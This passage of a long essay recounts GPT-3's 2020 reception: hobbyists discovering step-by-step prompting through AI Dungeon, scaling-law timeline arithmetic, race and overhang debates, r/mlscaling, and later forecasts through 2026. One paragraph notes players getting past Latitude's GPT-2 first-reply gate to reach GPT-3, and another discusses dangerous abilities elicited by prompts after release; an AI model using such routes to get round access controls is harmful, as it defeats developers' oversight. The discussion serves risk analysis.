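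Other players had the model do more of the planning. oceaninthemiddleofanisland got better results on algebra and logic by breaking problems into smaller steps, and better translations of Chinese poems by asking for a rough version first and then a polished one. For a programming puzzle, the user asked for five possible strategies, then for the most plausible one. The user pointed out that human writers go through several drafts, while people were asking GPT-3 to get everything right in a single pass.

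#### Why it works

GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If the first token of its reply has to be part of the final answer, all the work must fit into the computation for that token. When the model writes out an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, so the text serves as working memory. People rarely show their work at such length in ordinary writing, which is probably why GPT-3 didn't do it unprompted.

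Gwern offers a simple model of the gain. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the chance of getting each one right is p, and a single error ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then p multiplied by itself n times:

success = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five steps in a row right. At 99% per step, the chance is about 95%. Writing the steps out makes each one smaller and easier, and a modest gain on every step compounds into a large gain on the whole problem. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement from size alone might take a model more than ten times larger.

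The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats errors as independent and assumes that the model never catches one. But it also helps explain the flat curves and sudden jumps disputed earlier. Raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 60% lifts the five-step score only from 3% to 8%, which looks like no progress on a noisy graph, while the same improvement at higher reliability looks like a breakthrough. The formula also fits Gwern's observation that the trick seemed to work only in very large models, since a small model gets each step wrong too often for the steps to help.

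Researchers rediscovered the method more than once. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tested it formally and gave it the name now in use. By 2026 AI companies were training models to work this way. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how one of these models, from OpenAI, solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

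### An ability found after release

The order of events mattered to people worried about AI risk, even though arithmetic itself is harmless. OpenAI had tested GPT-3's arithmetic before release and published the scores, including poor ones for multiplication. Within weeks, hobbyists got better results from a version of the model that Latitude's fine-tuning had probably made worse. They had no access to its parameters and did no training of their own.

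If that could happen with multiplication, it could happen with something harmful. A developer might ask a new model for help with a dangerous task, get useless answers and release the model, and a stranger might later find a prompt that works. Gwern's rule about samples applies to developers as much as to the critics. A failed test before release shows that one set of prompts didn't work, but it doesn't establish the limits of what the model can do.

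The discovery also complicated forecasting. The curves people had drawn from OpenAI's results showed how GPT-3 performed with OpenAI's prompts. Better prompts could raise an existing model's scores without more computing power, and the scaling laws did not predict those gains. Anyone using the curves to estimate how far away a dangerous ability was had to allow for the possibility that better prompts might suddenly bring it closer.

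On the other hand, the players found the trick because there were so many of them and they tried things no research team would have thought of, including the wolf-girl. That is an argument for letting the public use a model while it is still too weak to do much damage. OpenAI had wanted to control who used GPT-3 and for what. Latitude used GPT-2 for the first reply to help keep the game from becoming a way around that control, but a determined player only had to get past one bad paragraph to reach GPT-3.

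## Shorter timelines and the founding of r/mlscaling, July 2020 onward

The reader whose email Marginal Revolution published that summer had thought AGI was "something like 20-50 years" away. After seeing what r/slatestarcodex users had got GPT-3 to do through Dragon, the reader could imagine future textbooks naming 2020 or 2021 as the year when "preliminary AGI first emerged".

The reader counted a system as AGI if it could pass for a person in conversation and solve general problems, and thought the AI Dungeon transcripts showed early versions of both abilities. By the email's figures, models had grown about tenfold in size in the eight months before GPT-2 and about a hundredfold in the 14 months after it, so the reader expected a much more powerful one within a year or two.

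Models did not keep growing at that rate. Another hundredfold step would have meant 17.5 trillion parameters by about the end of 2021. In October 2021, a LessWrong post reported a new model from Nvidia and Microsoft with 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

The email is one person's testimony, and the evidence for a wider change of mind on Reddit is also testimony from individuals. No study that counted or coded Reddit's 2020 posts about GPT-3 has turned up, though there are such studies for later years. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) sorted Reddit discussions of AI by topic and mood, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that predictions about AI's future fell from 5.6% of posts to 1.7% over the period it covered. Without a count for 2020, nobody can say how common the reader's reaction was. People who had just changed their minds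 were probably more likely to write about it than people who hadn't.

### From curves to dates

Gwern's estimate for a model that predicts text as well as a person shows how a scaling law can produce a year. His guess that people make half of GPT-3's error puts their loss at 0.86, and x is how many times GPT-3's computing power a model would need to match them:

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

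Training this model would cost about 2.2 million times as much as training GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the model would have cost $11 trillion in 2020. If costs halve every 16 months, 14 halvings would take a little under 19 years and divide the cost by 16,384, to about $670 million. The cost would fall below $1 billion around 2038.

A different assumption about spending gives a much earlier date. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate it would grow 2.2 million times in about six years. Gwern put the date at 2027 and commented that such results are a good reason to expect the trend to break. The projected cost supports his view, since a single training run would have cost more than $400 billion even after six years of falling costs.

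The estimate of human performance matters even more, because the exponent is so small that a slight change in the target loss greatly changes the computing power needed. If human loss were 1.24 instead of 0.86, a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would be enough. That would have cost $5 billion in 2020 and less than $1 billion by 2023, so changing this estimate can move the date by 15 years.

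The curve also has to hold over a millionfold increase in computing power that nobody had tested, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually. There also has to be enough training text. Under their rule for allocating computing power, a model with 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power needs about 50 times its training text, or 15 trillion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over 1 trillion. It suggested that developers could find at least ten times that amount by adding books, private email or video, if the financial incentive was large enough.

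Matching people at predicting text would not by itself enable a model to do their jobs, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fitted test scores to loss, used a scaling law to find the model size and amount of text needed for each score, and converted these into operations and dollars. To get from test scores to human-level AI, it borrowed the idea of horizon length from a draft report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Horizon length is how much work a model has to do before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. For predicting text, the horizon is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task that takes days to judge, the horizon might be 100,000 times longer, and training would cost 100,000 times as much.

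If costs halve every 16 months, they take 22 years to fall by that factor. The post's author was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea. People who agreed about OpenAI's graphs could therefore still disagree by decades about the date.

### The overhang and the race

The hardware overhang also worried people because the arrival date of advanced AI would depend mainly on when somebody decided to pay for it, and that could happen suddenly.

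Gwern took his historical case from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that powerful enough supercomputers would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them, so AI would have to wait until computing power became cheap. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards in a computer worth about $1,500. Gwern added that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains a powerful model can immediately run thousands of copies on the same machines.

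In 2020 he doubted that OpenAI's rivals would make the decision. He thought that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, was too practical and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece. Both had the money and staff, but he thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". On 26 October, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody had published a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters.

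LessWrong users argued about whether OpenAI was starting a race. OpenAI's defenders said that spending heavily now would make progress smoother later, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump. Critics answered that this works only if returns diminish before AGI, and that otherwise the spending just brings AGI sooner.

Another defence was that larger models were coming with or without OpenAI. Nvidia had already trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, and companies could see that bigger models worked better even without a theory of intelligence. On this view, OpenAI had sped up their arrival by a few years at most. Critics replied that companies had ignored neural networks for years when they could have profited from them, and that a few years mattered a great deal to anyone who expected AGI soon and wanted time to make it safe.

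One person worried that Gwern's case for scaling might encourage companies to compete with OpenAI. Others thought executives could work out the case for themselves once OpenAI had let outsiders try the model. Gwern's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible. By that reasoning, the GPT-3 paper gave away the most important fact, that such a model was possible, even though OpenAI kept the model on its own computers.

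### Whether experts' reassurances meant anything

Many AI researchers publicly dismissed the idea that advanced AI was near or dangerous. Gwern called their comments on risk "meaningless", because they would say the same thing whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. This is a claim about evidence, and Bayes' rule makes it precise:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(reassurance if scaling works) / P(reassurance if scaling fails)

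If researchers are equally likely to reassure the public in both cases, the fraction is 1 and their reassurance should not change a listener's mind. Gwern's evidence was that experts had confidently predicted failure throughout the mid-2010s, had been wrong, and had mostly not admitted it. He also complained that they wouldn't give numbers or name a result that would change their minds.

But researchers did give estimates in 2016, when Katja Grace asked 352 of them how soon AI would reach various milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked to.

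Later forecasts often underestimated AI progress. *Language models surprised us* reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, expected the best model of June 2022 to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model actually scored 50%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

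These misses show that the experts were too cautious, which is a different fault from the one Gwern alleged. A forecast of 2054 can turn out wrong, so it is more informative than a general reassurance. Gwern's charge also fails against specific criticism such as nostalgebraist's complaint about flat curves, which he would have had no reason to make if every curve had been rising steeply.

Gwern only partly met the standard of precision he asked of critics. He predicted that models of about 10 trillion parameters would solve WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but he admitted that he didn't know what larger models could do in general.

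### r/mlscaling

Gwern announced r/mlscaling on 30 October 2020, four days after noting that nobody had caught up with GPT-3. The announcement drew no comments on LessWrong. *ML Scaling Subreddit* describes a forum for machine learning that involves big numbers, such as "billions of parameters, millions of n, petaflops", where n is the number of training examples. Gwern compares this research to high-energy physics because both need specialised methods, large investments and collaboration between institutions.

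r/MachineLearning already covered new papers of every size. The new forum's list of topics begins with how large models work and who is building them, but it also asks "Who will pay & how?" and "What global consequences will there be?" Gwern thought the main obstacle to larger models was that nobody would pay for them, so on his view the question about money was also a question about timelines.

People could also use the forum to revisit predictions. In May 2022, Gwern posted a review there of GPT-3's first two years, with forecasts for the next two. Gwern links to an October 2024 thread in which someone else revisited those forecasts.

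### How the predictions turned out

Gwern himself reported that he had been wrong about rival organisations. By May 2022 several had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. In 2020 he had asked whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race towards much larger systems that combined text, images, video and robotics with planning. He answered "Roughly, yes" in a note added beside the question and dated October 2025.

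His 2022 forecasts had mixed results. He expected $10 million training runs to become routine and video generation to be the next big success. He suggested that automated mathematics might be close to a breakthrough, but the breakthrough came after his two-year window. He expected the largest image models to become hard to fool with doctored pictures, but he later noted that nobody had shown this and that researchers had dropped the question.

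Gwern says his most important mistake was predicting that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success panicked them into doing so. Gwern's excuse is that nobody can predict a "Sputnik moment", his term for a shock that makes rivals start spending. He had used the same phrase in 2020, when he asked whether any company would treat GPT-3 as one. He had understood that such a shock could start a race, but it came from ChatGPT two years later.

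#### The correction to the scaling law

The rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text also turned out to be wrong. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a hundredfold increase in computing power to train a model about 29 times larger on about 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should each grow about tenfold.

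They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about the same computing power.

This supported the view that more computing power makes better models, but it weakened the case of anyone who had measured progress in parameters, including the Marginal Revolution reader. It also made the 2038 estimate harder to believe. If text has to grow as fast as the model, a model trained with 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power would need nearly 1,500 times as much text, or about 450 trillion tokens. Gwern concluded in 2022 that parameter counts would stop rising for models of GPT-3's type.

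#### The case for disappointment

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist accepted that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but he doubted that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. In his view, the scaling curves were important if a noticeable gain in intelligence took ten times the computing power, but not if it took 100 successive tenfold increases.

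After reading tens of thousands of samples, he thought that larger models mostly made the same mistakes less often. He predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", that they would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and that little would come of it.

janus, another writer who experimented with GPT-3, replied that making mistakes less often can be enough, because of the same compounding that made step-by-step prompting work. On a task of 100 tokens that a single bad token would ruin, raising the accuracy per token from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from about 3 in 100,000 to 37%. nostalgebraist hadn't considered the argument before, but he asked why the quality of ordinary writing, which also takes many tokens, improved so smoothly. His own answer was that a slightly odd word rarely ruins a story.

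He had also added corrections before publishing. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, whereas he had expected gradual improvement nearly everywhere.

Todd's prediction about reasoning was much too low. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of important open problems.

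#### Size and later methods

That record doesn't show that size alone was enough, since Todd names four sources of progress. The 2020 argument was mostly about the first, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts at a task. Developers can also let a model use more computing power on each answer, usually by having it write out longer reasoning. Finally, they can surround it with software that lets it use tools and work through a task over many steps.

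By late 2024, according to a comment that Willison (2024) posted on his blog, larger models were improving less on hard tests than their predecessors had. According to the same comment, progress had continued, and perhaps sped up, because of methods like those in OpenAI's o3, which uses extra computing power when it answers. So nostalgebraist was more accurate about pretraining than about AI as a whole.

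The later methods still depended on size, since a model has to get each step right fairly often before long reasoning helps. Gwern had never expected text prediction to do everything, and the system he imagined in 2020 combined a much larger network with reinforcement learning and planning across thousands of tasks. Developers used all four methods together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

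Forecasters have since turned to other measurements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its dates on the length of the programming tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to measure how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

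Kokotajlo, whom GPT-3 had impressed in May 2020, co-wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. It forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. The forecast was based on an estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Gwern's faster calculation had also given 2027, but the match is a coincidence, because he was estimating when a model would predict text as well as a person.
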